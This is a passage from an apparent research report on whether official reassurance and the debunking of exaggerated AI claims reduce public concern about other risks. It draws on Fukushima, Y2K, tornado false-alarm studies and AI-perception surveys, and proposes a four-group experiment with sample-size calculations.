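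The comparison with other states makes this better evidence than a simple before-and-after survey, because national news about GM food should have affected both groups. But Vermont is a single state, and something else may have changed there at the same time. A federal law also replaced Vermont's within weeks, although some companies kept their labels. People in Vermont became calmer after companies had to disclose something they had expected to cause alarm. Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that labels give people a feeling of control, or more trust in the companies that sell the food. That would be the reverse of what happened with nuclear power in Japan, where companies put off safety improvements and concealed problems for fear of causing alarm.

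However, Kolodinsky and Lusk measured opposition to GM food in general, so their survey cannot show whether people became less worried about herbicides or about their own health. A label that says only that food contains GM ingredients is no evidence about either danger, so if it made people in Vermont less worried about resistant weeds, they had no good reason to be.

Neither the Vermont study nor the experiments on scientific agreement show whether telling people that GM food is safe to eat also lowers their concern about herbicide resistance or corporate control. Researchers could easily test this by showing half of their participants the safety evidence, then asking everyone about herbicide-resistant weeds, seed prices and the power of the companies. A better test would also give some participants a version that mentions the weeds alongside the safety evidence, as the National Academies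 did, to see whether that prevents any drop in concern.

### The cases without an inquiry

Unlike psychologists, investigators in the Japanese and British inquiries could read internal documents and question the people who made the decisions, so they could show how a promise to the public led to a particular decision not to prepare. But they could not observe what the same country would have done without the promise. Even a more candid Japanese industry might have skimped on sea walls to save money.

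The nearest thing to a comparison is the parliamentary inquiry's brief look at Onagawa and Tokai Daini, two other nuclear plants hit by the same earthquake and tsunami. Neither had a major accident. According to Lukner and Sakaki, the inquiry put this down to "lucky coincidence" because their preparations for a tsunami had also been inadequate. If so, the same complacency led to disaster at only one of the three plants. Had the wave been smaller at Fukushima, there would have been no inquiry, and hardly anyone outside Japan would have heard of the safety myth.

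Governments hold inquiries when things go badly, so the famous reassurances are mostly failures, and the successes are easy to forget. In 2008 some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a new particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN, the laboratory that built it, published a safety review explaining that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions throughout the Earth's history without destroying it. The collider started up that September, and the feared disaster did not happen.

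Nine days after the accelerator started, an electrical fault damaged dozens of magnets and released tonnes of helium into the tunnel. CERN explained publicly what had gone wrong and took more than a year to repair the machine and add new protection. Its engineers could do this without embarrassment because CERN had promised only that the collisions would not destroy the world. If it had told the public that the accelerator was absolutely safe, each new safety valve would have looked like an admission that this was false.

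CERN also had an easier job than the others because it had a strong physical argument against one specific disaster, whereas nobody in 1989 could have shown that BSE would not infect people. The absence of visible harm from CERN's reassurance is also weak evidence, since nobody measured whether it made the public less concerned about other risks from scientific research.

To estimate how often official reassurance does harm, researchers would need a list of reassurances that wasn't selected by outcome, such as every statement over ten years in which a food safety agency called a product safe. They could then check how many of those statements proved wrong and whether the agency relaxed its precautions after making them, including in cases where no harm followed.

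## Did Y2K teach people to ignore later warnings?

Officials can also damage their credibility by warning of a disaster that doesn't happen. In the late 1990s, governments warned that a computer fault called Y2K, or the millennium bug, could disrupt everything from payrolls to electricity at the start of 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and hardly anything failed. Many people now remember Y2K as a false alarm, and some cite it as a reason to doubt warnings about AI.

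The Y2K fault was real and easy to understand. Computer memory was expensive in the 1960s, so programmers saved space by writing years with two digits. *New Initials, Old Issues* (Loeb, 2026) gives the example of calculating the age of someone born in 1950. In 1999, a computer subtracts 50 from 99 and correctly gets 49. In 2000, it subtracts 50 from 00 and gets −50. Some systems would keep working anyway, some would fill their records with wrong figures and some would stop working, and it was almost impossible to predict which. The computer scientist Robert Bemer urged "extreme caution" about two-digit years in 1971, but concern became widespread only a few years before 2000.

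### How public opinion changed

Americans became less concerned about Y2K well before the new year. The polling company Gallup (1999) found that 56% were very or somewhat concerned in December 1998, but only 36% were by August 1999. The share who expected major problems fell from 34% to 11% over the same period, and was 12% in a November poll (Gallup, 1999). In New Zealand, Scoop's *Massive Y2K Survey* (1999) reports that the share who were concerned had fallen from 48% to 35% by September.

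Worry fell even though people were hearing more about the problem. The share of Americans who had heard "a great deal" about it rose from 39% to 70% in the year to November 1999. Gallup thought that agencies, banks and utilities had calmed people by telling them that repairs were going well. Utne Reader's *Leaders on Y2K Preparedness Gloomy Over Drop in Public Interest* reported much the same explanation from campaigners who wanted communities to prepare for the worst. But less worry did not always mean less preparation. Between March and November, the share of Americans expecting major problems fell from 21% to 12%, while the share who said they would probably stockpile food and water stayed at about 40%.

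Three polls asked whether the alarm had been justified. Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate* (2000) reports a poll taken just before the new year, and CBS News' *Poll* (2000) reports one taken just after. In 2024, YouGov asked Americans aged 30 and over to look back.

| Date of poll | Favourable answer | Unfavourable answer |
|---|---|---|
| December 28, 1999 | The warnings were necessary precautions: 59% | The warnings were unnecessary overreactions: 38% |
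| January 2, 2000 | Time and effort spent on repairs explain the lack of problems: 63% | The problems were not serious to begin with: 32% |
| January 2024 | Y2K was a serious problem, effectively managed: 14% | Y2K was an exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources: 68% |

The questions differ, so the table probably overstates how much opinion changed. Gallup asked about the warnings before anyone knew the outcome, while CBS News asked why so little had gone wrong. YouGov asked about the size of the problem and the quality of the response in a single question, so people who thought the repairs were necessary but cost too much had no good answer to choose. Some of YouGov's respondents were only five years old in 1999. Still, these differences probably don't explain the whole drop from 63% to 14%.

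The CBS News poll is the most revealing because respondents already knew that the new year had passed quietly. Most still credited the repairs, so the lack of a disaster evidently had not convinced them that there had never been a danger. If many changed their minds later, it may be because predictions of collapse are easier to remember than two years of checking software.

People's memories of their own behaviour may have changed as well. About a quarter of Americans told CBS News they had stocked up on food or water, but only 7% of YouGov's respondents remembered their family stockpiling supplies. Of those respondents, 72% remembered most other people being concerned, but only 32% said they had been concerned themselves. Asking people today is therefore a poor way to find out how Y2K affected them.

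The National Science Foundation (1999) funded surveys to track how people's views of the Y2K risk changed during 1999. The risk researcher Donald MacGregor later wrote about the episode in *Public response to Y2K* (2003). For the Oregon Survey Research Laboratory's *Y2K Perceptions Survey, December 1999* (1999), interviewers asked people whether they worried more about Y2K or about each of 14 other problems, including house fires and contaminated drinking water. They also asked whether Y2K was a one-time problem or the beginning of many more, and whether it had "only been created so some people can make money".

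Those questions are useful for studying spillover. If the same people had become less worried about other technological problems after January 2000 passed uneventfully, or more inclined to think that experts invent dangers for profit, Y2K might have taught them a general lesson. But a survey from December 1999 can only show what people thought beforehand.

### Did the repairs prevent a disaster?

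People still disagree about whether Y2K was a false alarm. When a predicted tornado doesn't arrive, everyone can see that the alarm was false, because a warning can't stop a tornado. But a warning about a computer fault can lead people to fix it, so January 1, 2000 would have been quiet whether the repairs had prevented a disaster or there had never been much to repair.

John Koskinen, who coordinated the American response to Y2K, said shortly afterwards that the world as people knew it would have ended if everyone had stopped work on the problem two years earlier. Loeb also calls Y2K a challenge "successfully met". MacGregor's chapter cites media estimates of the cost of about $100 billion for the United States and $450 billion for the world.

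The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 1999 that the danger was overstated, and in *The Y2K scare* (2005) he concluded that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. His main evidence comes from countries and firms that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K committee first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. In November, a British body called Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Those countries had no serious failures, and neither did most of the small businesses and schools that hadn't prepared.

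The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which Koskinen chaired, replied that small firms may have had faults but fixed them too quickly to report. In surveys before the new year, over 70% of companies had said that they had already had Y2K glitches, and the public had noticed almost none of them. Quiggin took this as support for a policy he calls "fix on failure", because a firm that could repair a fault before customers noticed could have waited for the fault to appear.

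A second reply was that countries such as Italy had fewer computers to go wrong. Quiggin thought this absurd for a rich country, and pointed out that older systems should have been more vulnerable. Defenders of the repairs also said that less prepared countries had benefited from American work. Quiggin answered that this is inconsistent with the claim that engineers had to check vast numbers of individual devices. But a company can repair software once and then supply it to customers everywhere, so American spending could have protected some Italian firms.

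A bigger limitation of the comparison with Italy is that Italy did repair critical systems, though critics thought it had not done enough. Its quiet new year is strong evidence that checking every minor device was unnecessary, but much weaker evidence about what would have happened if nobody had repaired the systems that run banks or air traffic control. Quiggin would have repaired critical systems vigorously and fixed most of the others only when they failed. His disagreement with the people who did the repairs is therefore narrower than the words "hoax" and "disaster averted" suggest.

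Quiggin also thought the evidence available by mid-1999 should have settled the matter. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would occur in 1999, which would mean roughly two in 2000 for every one in 1999. Nobody had reported a critical system failing in 1999, so his best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was also zero, even without further repairs.

That was a good reason to doubt predictions of general collapse, but the estimate was less certain than it looks. If critical failures happened independently and averaged three in a year like 1999, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none. At that average, Gartner's ratio would imply five or six in 2000. Repairs made before or during 1999 may also have helped prevent failures that year.

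In *Y2K*, a blog post written 25 years after the event, Quiggin says hardly anyone has changed their mind. The replies from programmers show why. One had filled out a compliance report for a calculator program that didn't use the date. Another had worked on laboratory software in Queensland and found faults that would have affected a company testing samples from millions of patients. Both could be right about their own work, but we can't tell from either job how much of the total spending was worthwhile.

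Governments made little effort to find out whether the Y2K spending was worthwhile. Australia spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, and Quiggin found that the official account was a self-congratulatory 17-page report that did not compare costs and benefits. He thinks the incentives discouraged scepticism from the start. A manager who advised against repairs would have been blamed, and perhaps sued, if anything failed, while one who spent too much could say the spending had prevented failures.

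People can still blame officials for a mild outcome. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, writes that after a mild disease outbreak people are angry with officials for hyping the risk and wasting money, while after a severe one they ask why officials didn't warn them more. Someone who judges a warning only by what happened next will blame officials for good precautions as well as needless ones.

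### Do false alarms cost lives?

Weather warnings provide better evidence than Y2K because forecasters issue many of them and usually learn soon afterwards whether, for example, a tornado came. Researchers call the tendency to respond less after false alarms the cry wolf effect or the false alarm effect.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used American casualty records from 1986 to 2004 to test whether false alarms make later warnings less effective. The false-alarm ratio is the share of tornado warnings that no tornado follows. After they adjusted for other differences, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where this ratio was one standard deviation higher.

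Forecasters can't solve this just by warning less often, because they would miss more tornadoes or give people less time to shelter. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and warning times had effects of about the same size, and concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives by trading one for the other.

These figures come from comparing places, without asking victims whether earlier false alarms had led them to stay where they were. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor and colleagues (2015) studied what people thought and did. They found that a county's actual false-alarm rate predicted how residents responded to warnings, but not what they believed the rate to be.

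That is puzzling if people ignore warnings because they think forecasters are unreliable. They may have learned from experience without being able to estimate how accurate warnings are, or copied neighbours who no longer take shelter. Counties with many false alarms may also differ in unmeasured ways. In any case, a survey that measured only how accurate people think warnings are could miss the effect.

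Embarrassment may matter too, as it did for some patients after a medical all-clear. *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing note, points out that people who act on a false alarm can feel foolish for believing it. They might hesitate at the next warning even if they trust the forecaster as much as before.

Experiments can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places. LeClerc and Joslyn, at the University of Washington, tested how false alarms affected people's willingness to take precautions after official warnings of bad weather. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad weather warnings most effective if probability included, new research suggests*, false alarms made people less likely to follow the advice, and warnings worked best when they included a probability. The size of the effect may be different in a real storm, when people have to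 decide whether to wake their children and go down to the cellar.

Other studies suggest that the false alarm effect is overstated, and Trainor and colleagues describe the findings as mixed. One reason may be that researchers measure different things, such as deaths, reported behaviour and beliefs about accuracy, which need not change together. People also define a false alarm differently. If a tornado hits one end of a county, a forecaster may count the warning as correct, while a family at the other end remembers sheltering for nothing. Someone else may see a near miss as proof that the warning was worth heeding. Studies based on the official false-alarm rate can therefore reach different conclusions from studies based on residents' own accounts.

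Including a probability in a warning helps only if people later judge the warning by it. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, villagers see no wolf and call the boy an alarmist, although he had told them that a wolf was unlikely. If his estimates are right, ten such warnings in a row have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of passing without a wolf. By then the villagers may have stopped listening to him, even though he made no mistake.

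Tornado research also doesn't directly answer the question about Y2K, because it tests whether false alarms about tornadoes weaken later tornado warnings, which usually come from the same forecasters. Y2K was a single event, and warnings about AI come from different people and concern a different danger. As in the earlier calculation about two warnings, a listener's distrust should carry over only to the extent that she thinks the Y2K and AI warnings share a source.

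None of the tornado studies or Y2K polls links Y2K to people ignoring a later warning. The CBS News poll comes closest, because many Americans had also expected a terrorist attack at the new year. When none came, the share who thought terrorism would increase over the coming century fell from 69% in mid-December to 45%. One quiet weekend is very little evidence about a century, and the September 11 attacks came 20 months later. But the change followed good news about terrorism itself, and most people credited the government's precautions, so it doesn't show that the lack of computer failures made anyone less worried about anything else.

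### Y2K as an argument about AI

In September 2026, a week after Coxon's warning, Strom (2026) wrote in *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID* that there was circumstantial evidence, but no direct proof, that the "AI panic" was planned and the incidents behind it were staged. His title groups Y2K with COVID-19, which killed millions, and so shows how loosely people use the Y2K comparison.

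Other writers made similar arguments from different examples. *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) lists failed predictions of catastrophic war, including a British prime minister's warning after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilization. *AI alarmism is all too human* (Pitcher, 2026) describes the history of technology as full of apocalyptic warnings.

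A long record of failed predictions is a fair reason for some initial doubt about the next one. But the record of human extinction predictions would look the same whether the danger had been large or small, because nobody would be left to record one that came true. That objection doesn't apply to many of Mueller's examples, since historians could have survived the ruin of Europe and written about it. Still, a failed forecast about chemical weapons doesn't help us judge whether an AI system could resist being shut down.

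People also use Y2K to argue for taking AI risks more seriously. In *10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K*, the blogger Bryan (2026) thinks the same thing will happen with AI safety as with Y2K, where experts warned of a danger, others removed it, and the public decided that the experts were wrong. He leaves out the countries and firms that did little and had few problems. He is more convincing when he says that Y2K had a fixed date and a known repair, while AI has neither.

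Loeb uses Y2K to shift attention from the end of the world to banks, telecommunications and energy companies, which are building AI into systems that people depend on without noticing. He compares this with the two-digit year, a cheap and sensible shortcut that became dangerous only after decades of use. *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective* (Smith, 2026) has the tagline "The nation needs to modernize, but safely", so even calling the AI scare the new Y2K need not mean that the danger is imaginary.

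People can use the same event to support opposite conclusions, so these articles are poor evidence that Y2K made anyone sceptical of warnings about AI. Someone who already doubts those warnings may find Y2K a convenient example. To test its effect, researchers could randomly assign people to read that Y2K was a false alarm, that repairs prevented a disaster, or nothing about it. Everyone would then read the same well-founded warning about AI-assisted cyberattacks. If the false-alarm story made people less willing to protect their accounts, that would suggest Y2K's reputation as a false alarm contributes to people ignoring later warnings.

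Even if Quiggin is right about Y2K, his argument applies only to some AI risks. Waiting to fix things until they fail makes sense when the failures are small and repairable, like a wrong date on a bus ticket. A bank can sometimes refund a customer after a fraud, but nobody could repair human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Critics such as Marcus doubt that AI will cause either, and they may be right, but they need to show it with arguments about AI rather than Y2K.

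## Has the effect been tested for AI?

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment that corrects an exaggerated claim about AI and then measures concern about other AI dangers. Most of the closest experiments raise people's fears about AI instead of lowering them. They still show whether changing one belief about AI affects others, and they suggest how small an effect a direct test would have to detect.

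### Does fear of extinction crowd out other fears?

The largest experiments tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three of them, with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

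Participants in three of the groups each read five headlines with a few lines of text. One group read only about existential risk, another only about immediate risks, and the third only about AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the answers.

In the first experiment, in February 2024, 3,000 Americans rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question mixed up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so in May they asked another 3,000 people, half of them British, about likelihood and impact separately. In June they used all three measures with 4,800 Americans.

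The table shows how people who read about existential risk differed from the control group. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. This study had 69 registered hypotheses, so we would expect three or four to pass that test by chance even if none of the headlines had any effect. The adjusted p-values account for this.

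| Rating | Experiment and scale | Difference | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
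| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven differences for immediate risks is negative. In May, people who had read about extinction thought the impact of immediate harms would be 0.42 points smaller, as critics of doom talk would predict. That result only just missed significance. In the larger June experiment, the difference was slightly positive. Its coefficient and unadjusted p-value imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in May does not fit the June data well.

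Hoes and Gilardi conclude that fear of extinction does not distract people from immediate harms. Participants in the June experiment also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, even after reading about extinction. This is further evidence against the idea that people have a finite pool of worry.

But these experiments raised a fear, whereas debunkers try to lower one. If the effects simply reversed, debunking extinction fears might make people worry less about fraud, whereas critics such as Ball hope it would make them worry more. In February, the headlines increased AI's perceived capability to cause immediate harms about two thirds as much as its perceived capability to cause existential harms. The June results were in the same direction but not statistically significant.

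The effects would not necessarily reverse. Someone who reads that AI could destroy humanity may conclude that AI is very powerful, and a powerful AI would also be better at spreading misinformation. Arguing that today's systems are weak might undo both beliefs, but arguing only that nobody has explained how an AI would kill everyone gives readers no reason to think AI is bad at spreading misinformation.

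The headlines about AI's benefits are the closest thing to reassurance in these experiments. The article graphs the ratings of people who read them but gives no coefficients for the headlines' effect on either kind of concern. Another researcher could calculate both from the public data. Participants in the May experiment also reported how they felt about AI. Those answers would help test whether a general feeling connects their judgements, but the article doesn't include them. Even a clear result would be hard to apply to debunking, because a headline about something AI does well does not contradict any claim about danger.

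Surveys of individuals also can't show whether talk of extinction diverts money or regulators' attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, accepts the result for individuals but leaves open the question about institutions.

### Good news and bad news about energy

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, come closer to testing reassurance. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read about how AI can save energy, to read about how much energy AI consumes, or to read nothing. Participants then rated AI's likely effects on scales from −100 to 100. These are the differences from the group that read nothing:

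| AI's expected effect on | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Their own lives | +3.3 (not significant) | −5.7 |
| Their work | −2.3 (not significant) | −5.7 |
| Humanity | +1.8 (not significant) | −10.5 |

Bad news about energy made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, although the text was only about the environment. The effects on how people thought AI would affect their own lives and work are less certain, because they disappear if the analysis leaves out control variables such as previous use of AI. Good news about energy had no detectable effect on any of these wider judgements.

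This result offers some encouragement to anyone who wants to calm one fear without calming the rest, but the experiment was too imprecise to rule out that good news spills over as much as bad news does. Bad news changed views about humanity about 36% as much as it changed views about the environment. If good news spilled over in the same proportion, it would have raised the rating for humanity by about 7 points, which is within the confidence interval for good news of roughly −4 to +8.

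The two texts also differed in scope. The good news was mainly about saving energy in buildings, while the bad news was about AI in general. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this could explain why only the bad news affected wider views. Similarly, debunking a specific claim may affect concern about other risks less than broad reassurance would. But this experiment can't show whether the difference came from the scope of the texts or from whether the news was good or bad.

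People who read the good news about energy savings in buildings became more willing to pay for a chatbot, by 8 points, even though a chatbot would not provide those savings. According to the abstract, good news also reduced support for regulation, but this was environmental regulation, and the overall drop of 4.2 points was not statistically significant.

The good news in this experiment, that AI saves energy in offices, is compatible with everything people have heard about the energy AI consumes. It gives readers a reason to be less afraid without telling them that any claim was false.

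### Do worries about AI rise and fall together?

If people have one overall level of worry about AI, successfully debunking one fear might also reduce their concern about the others. In October 2025, the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans how concerned they were about 16 possible problems, including scams, job losses, biased decisions and superintelligence (Travis M., *Study Report*). People who worried more about one problem tended to worry more about all the others. The average correlation was 0.48, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers.

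Hoes and Gilardi found in their own analysis that existential and immediate risks belong to separate factors. This can be consistent with the previous finding, because people can distinguish the two groups of risks and still tend to worry about both or neither.

A correlation doesn't show what happens when one worry changes. The worries may be correlated because anxious people worry about everything, or because some people pick high numbers on any survey. In either case, persuading them that superintelligence is far off wouldn't change their worry about scams. The survey also included a small experiment, in which half the participants read a fuller description of each danger, with examples. Their concern was only 0.14 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that was not statistically significant. A short debunking may have a similarly small effect in the other direction.

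Another experiment suggests that some beliefs about AI can change while others don't. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers' views change when writers describe AI in human terms, as reporters did when they wrote that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue". Of the 815 participants, 718 read articles about AI that did or didn't use such language. The language made little or no difference to their views. Removing it may therefore calm readers less than critics of AI hype expect, at least after a single sitting.

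The remaining 97 people read excerpts about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. Hou and colleagues compared their answers from before and after the reading using Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. People's view of AI's overall effect on society became more negative, and the data fit a change about 147,000 times better than no change. Confidence in safety testing also fell, with a Bayes factor of 37. For beliefs about whether AI will replace human workers, the data fit no change seven times better than a change. The result was inconclusive for beliefs about losing control of AI, which one might expect the excerpts to affect most.

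Part of the apparent change in views on safety testing may come from the questions, because people answered different ones before and after reading, always in the same order. The questions about work were mostly about whether AI would match or replace doctors, teachers and other experts, which someone can expect without fearing it. Still, a text can evidently make people think worse of AI without changing everything they believe about it.

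Two other studies often come up in arguments about how to talk about extinction, but neither measured spillover. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and gave the talk, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. The audience's median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% before the talk to 70% after it.

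The change from 50% to 70% is a move of only one range, because people chose from seven ranges and these figures are the midpoints of neighbouring ones. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 gave the same answer, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. The mean rose by only about 6 points. There was no control group, the audience had chosen to attend, and some may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. The most useful detail for a test of debunking is that people who knew little about the subject changed their minds most. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it raised their estimates, compared with none of the ten who called themselves experts.

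Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people to find out which AI risks would move the public to act. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers, who want to mobilise the public, recommend campaigning on everyday concerns. If they are right that fear of extinction rarely moves people to act, debunking that fear will not by itself lose campaigners much support. They would lose more if the debunking also reduced concern about jobs or children.

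### Corrections of other claims about AI

The writer Andy Masley has publicly corrected an exaggerated claim about AI's water use. Undark (2025) reports that he had noticed people at parties talking grimly about the water he used by asking ChatGPT a question, before publishing a widely shared post called "The AI Water Issue Is Fake". The journalist Karen Hao, whose water figures he had challenged, said she would work with her publisher to fix the errors.

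Pollsters have tested a reassuring message about data centres' water use, but not its effect on other fears. The Rainey Center, an advocacy group, told American voters that modern data centres recycle water much as car washes do. Afterwards, 37% said they had become more supportive and 6% said less. But reading people a favourable statement and then asking whether it helped encourages them to say yes. The message was also a general reassurance and did not correct any particular figure.

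A better test may come from *Perceptions of AI and the Environment* (Abel and Kalra, 2026), a registered trial planned with 1,400 Americans. One group would read about local effects of data centres, such as water shortages, another would read how much energy different AI tasks use, and a control group would read neither. The energy figures could correct the beliefs of people who overestimate AI's energy use. But the main outcomes are attitudes to AI and use of it, so the trial may show whether people like AI more but not whether they worry less about real risks such as fraud. The registry lists no results yet.

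Some people also believe that chatbots are conscious, although most experts see little or no evidence for it. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) is a philosophy paper about whether anyone should try to correct this belief, but nobody seems to have tested how a correction affects people's other beliefs. Such a test would be an awkward way to study spillover, because few people see conscious chatbots as a danger. AI suffering ranked last by a wide margin among the 16 concerns in the Clearer Thinking survey.

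### What the polls found in September 2026

Polls from the weeks after Coxon's warning give no sign that Marcus's rebuttal or Trump's "hoax" post calmed the public. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on September 16 that about two thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could do so. A Yahoo News and YouGov survey from October 2025, cited in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), found that 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. The difference between the two figures may come entirely from the wording, since a person can see a moderate risk of something she thinks unlikely.

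Concern about other dangers was high too. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found growing concern about AI in a poll from September 18 to 21. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans feared for jobs and wanted to slow AI down without stopping it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, but people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm each other. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found a similar mood in Britain.

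A general collapse in concern would probably have shown up in at least one of these polls, but a modest spillover would not, because the rebuttals came in the same weeks as several alarming warnings.

Any future experiment should examine political differences. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that between 2023 and September 2026 the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Perhaps conservatives had listened to debunkers they trusted. But a three-year comparison can't separate that from everything else that happened, and a gap may have opened long before Trump called the danger a hoax. In the Clearer Thinking survey of October 2025, politics did not predict overall concern about AI, although that survey was small and covered many dangers besides extinction.

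### How to test it directly

An experiment with four randomly assigned groups could answer the question. One of the water figures that Hao agreed to fix would be a good target for debunking, because Hao published it and accepts that it was wrong, so the researchers wouldn't have to take sides in a dispute.

| Group | What people read |
|---|---|
| No message about AI | An article of the same length about something else |
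| Specific correction | The published figure was too high, and how the mistake happened |
| Correction with remaining risks | The same text, then a statement that AI fraud and cyberattacks are real and that the mistake about water has no bearing on them |
| Broad reassurance | An expert explains that fears about AI are overblown |

Comparing the specific correction with no message would show whether correcting one error lowers other concerns. Comparing the two corrections would show whether naming the remaining risks prevents this. The broad reassurance tests whether the questions can detect spillover. If people who read that AI fears in general are overblown still worry as much about fraud as before, either the message was unconvincing or the questions were not sensitive enough.

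Water use is a milder subject than human extinction, so the researchers should repeat the experiment with a claim about extinction. One candidate is the claim that Coxon said AI *will* kill everyone by the end of the decade. The specific correction would be that Coxon wrote "could", which is true whether or not extinction is a serious possibility.

Everyone would then rate the target claim, several other exaggerated claims and several well-founded concerns. Ratings of the other exaggerated claims would show whether the correction had made people more doubtful in general. One such claim might be the rumour that criminals can empty any bank account after hearing one word of the owner's voice. The well-founded concerns should be ones that both sides of the extinction debate accept, such as scams and cyberattacks.

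To test whether distrust causes the spillover, the researchers would have to vary who gives the warnings. Before the correction, all participants could read a few short warnings about AI, including the false one. Half would get the fraud warning from the organisation that got the water figure wrong, and half would get it from their bank. Both groups need the same warning because if a campaign group warned about cyberattacks and a bank warned about fraud, any difference in concern could be due to either the source or the danger.

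The explanations for spillover predict different results:

| Explanation | Fraud warning from the discredited source | Fraud warning from the bank | What else should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less trust in that source | Less concern | No change | Trust in the source falls |
| Better feeling about AI | Less concern | Less concern | People like AI more |
| Practice at arguing back | Little change at first | Little change at first | A new warning persuades people less a week later |
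| More worry to spare | More concern | More concern | Worry about unrelated threats rises too |

Distrust could also spread to the bank, so the researchers would have to ask about trust in the bank separately from feelings about AI. A first experiment doesn't need to vary who delivers the correction, because Brodeur and colleagues attributed their texts to either a scientist or a journalist and found almost no difference.

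Participants should answer the questions immediately and again after a week, since the effects of fact-checks can disappear by then. In the second survey, half of them could read a new, accurate warning about AI fraud before answering, to test whether the debunking had made them harder to persuade. Participants could also be asked whether they would report a suspicious call or change a password, to see whether any loss of concern affects what they plan to do. Afterwards, the researchers should explain the study fully to the reassured group, because some might have become less careful about real scams.

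### How many people it would take

Spillover from one short text is likely to be small. In the energy experiment, the clearest spillover was 36% as large as the direct effect. If a correction lowered belief in the claim it targeted by 0.3 standard deviations, the same ratio would give a spillover of about 0.1 standard deviations. That is a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale where answers typically have a standard deviation of 2.5.

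To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups at the usual 0.05 threshold, the number of people in each group must be about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570.

The figure 1.96 comes from the threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance. Four groups would need about 6,280 people in total. To allow for a fifth of participants not returning after a week, the researchers would have to recruit about 7,850. They would also be comparing three messages with the control group, which makes a false positive more likely than a single comparison would. A simple correction for this raises the number per group to about 2,090, before allowing for dropouts.

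Most existing experiments on AI are far too small to test this. In Hou's study, 97 people read about catastrophe. With that many people in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, and less chance of detecting a smaller one.

Asking about concern before the experiment as well as after it would reduce the number of participants needed, because the researchers could allow for how worried each person was to begin with. If people's answers before and after correlate at 0.7, about 800 per group would be enough. But asking about fraud just before a correction reminds people of it and may hint at the purpose of the study. Asking several days earlier would reduce that problem.

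It is harder to test whether adding a statement of remaining risks helps. If the plain correction lowers concern about fraud by 0.1 standard deviations and the added statement prevents half of that, the two corrections differ by 0.05 standard deviations. Halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed, to about 6,280 in each of those groups. An experiment with 1,570 per group could detect a statement that removes the spillover entirely, but would probably miss a partial benefit.

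### What no significant effect would mean

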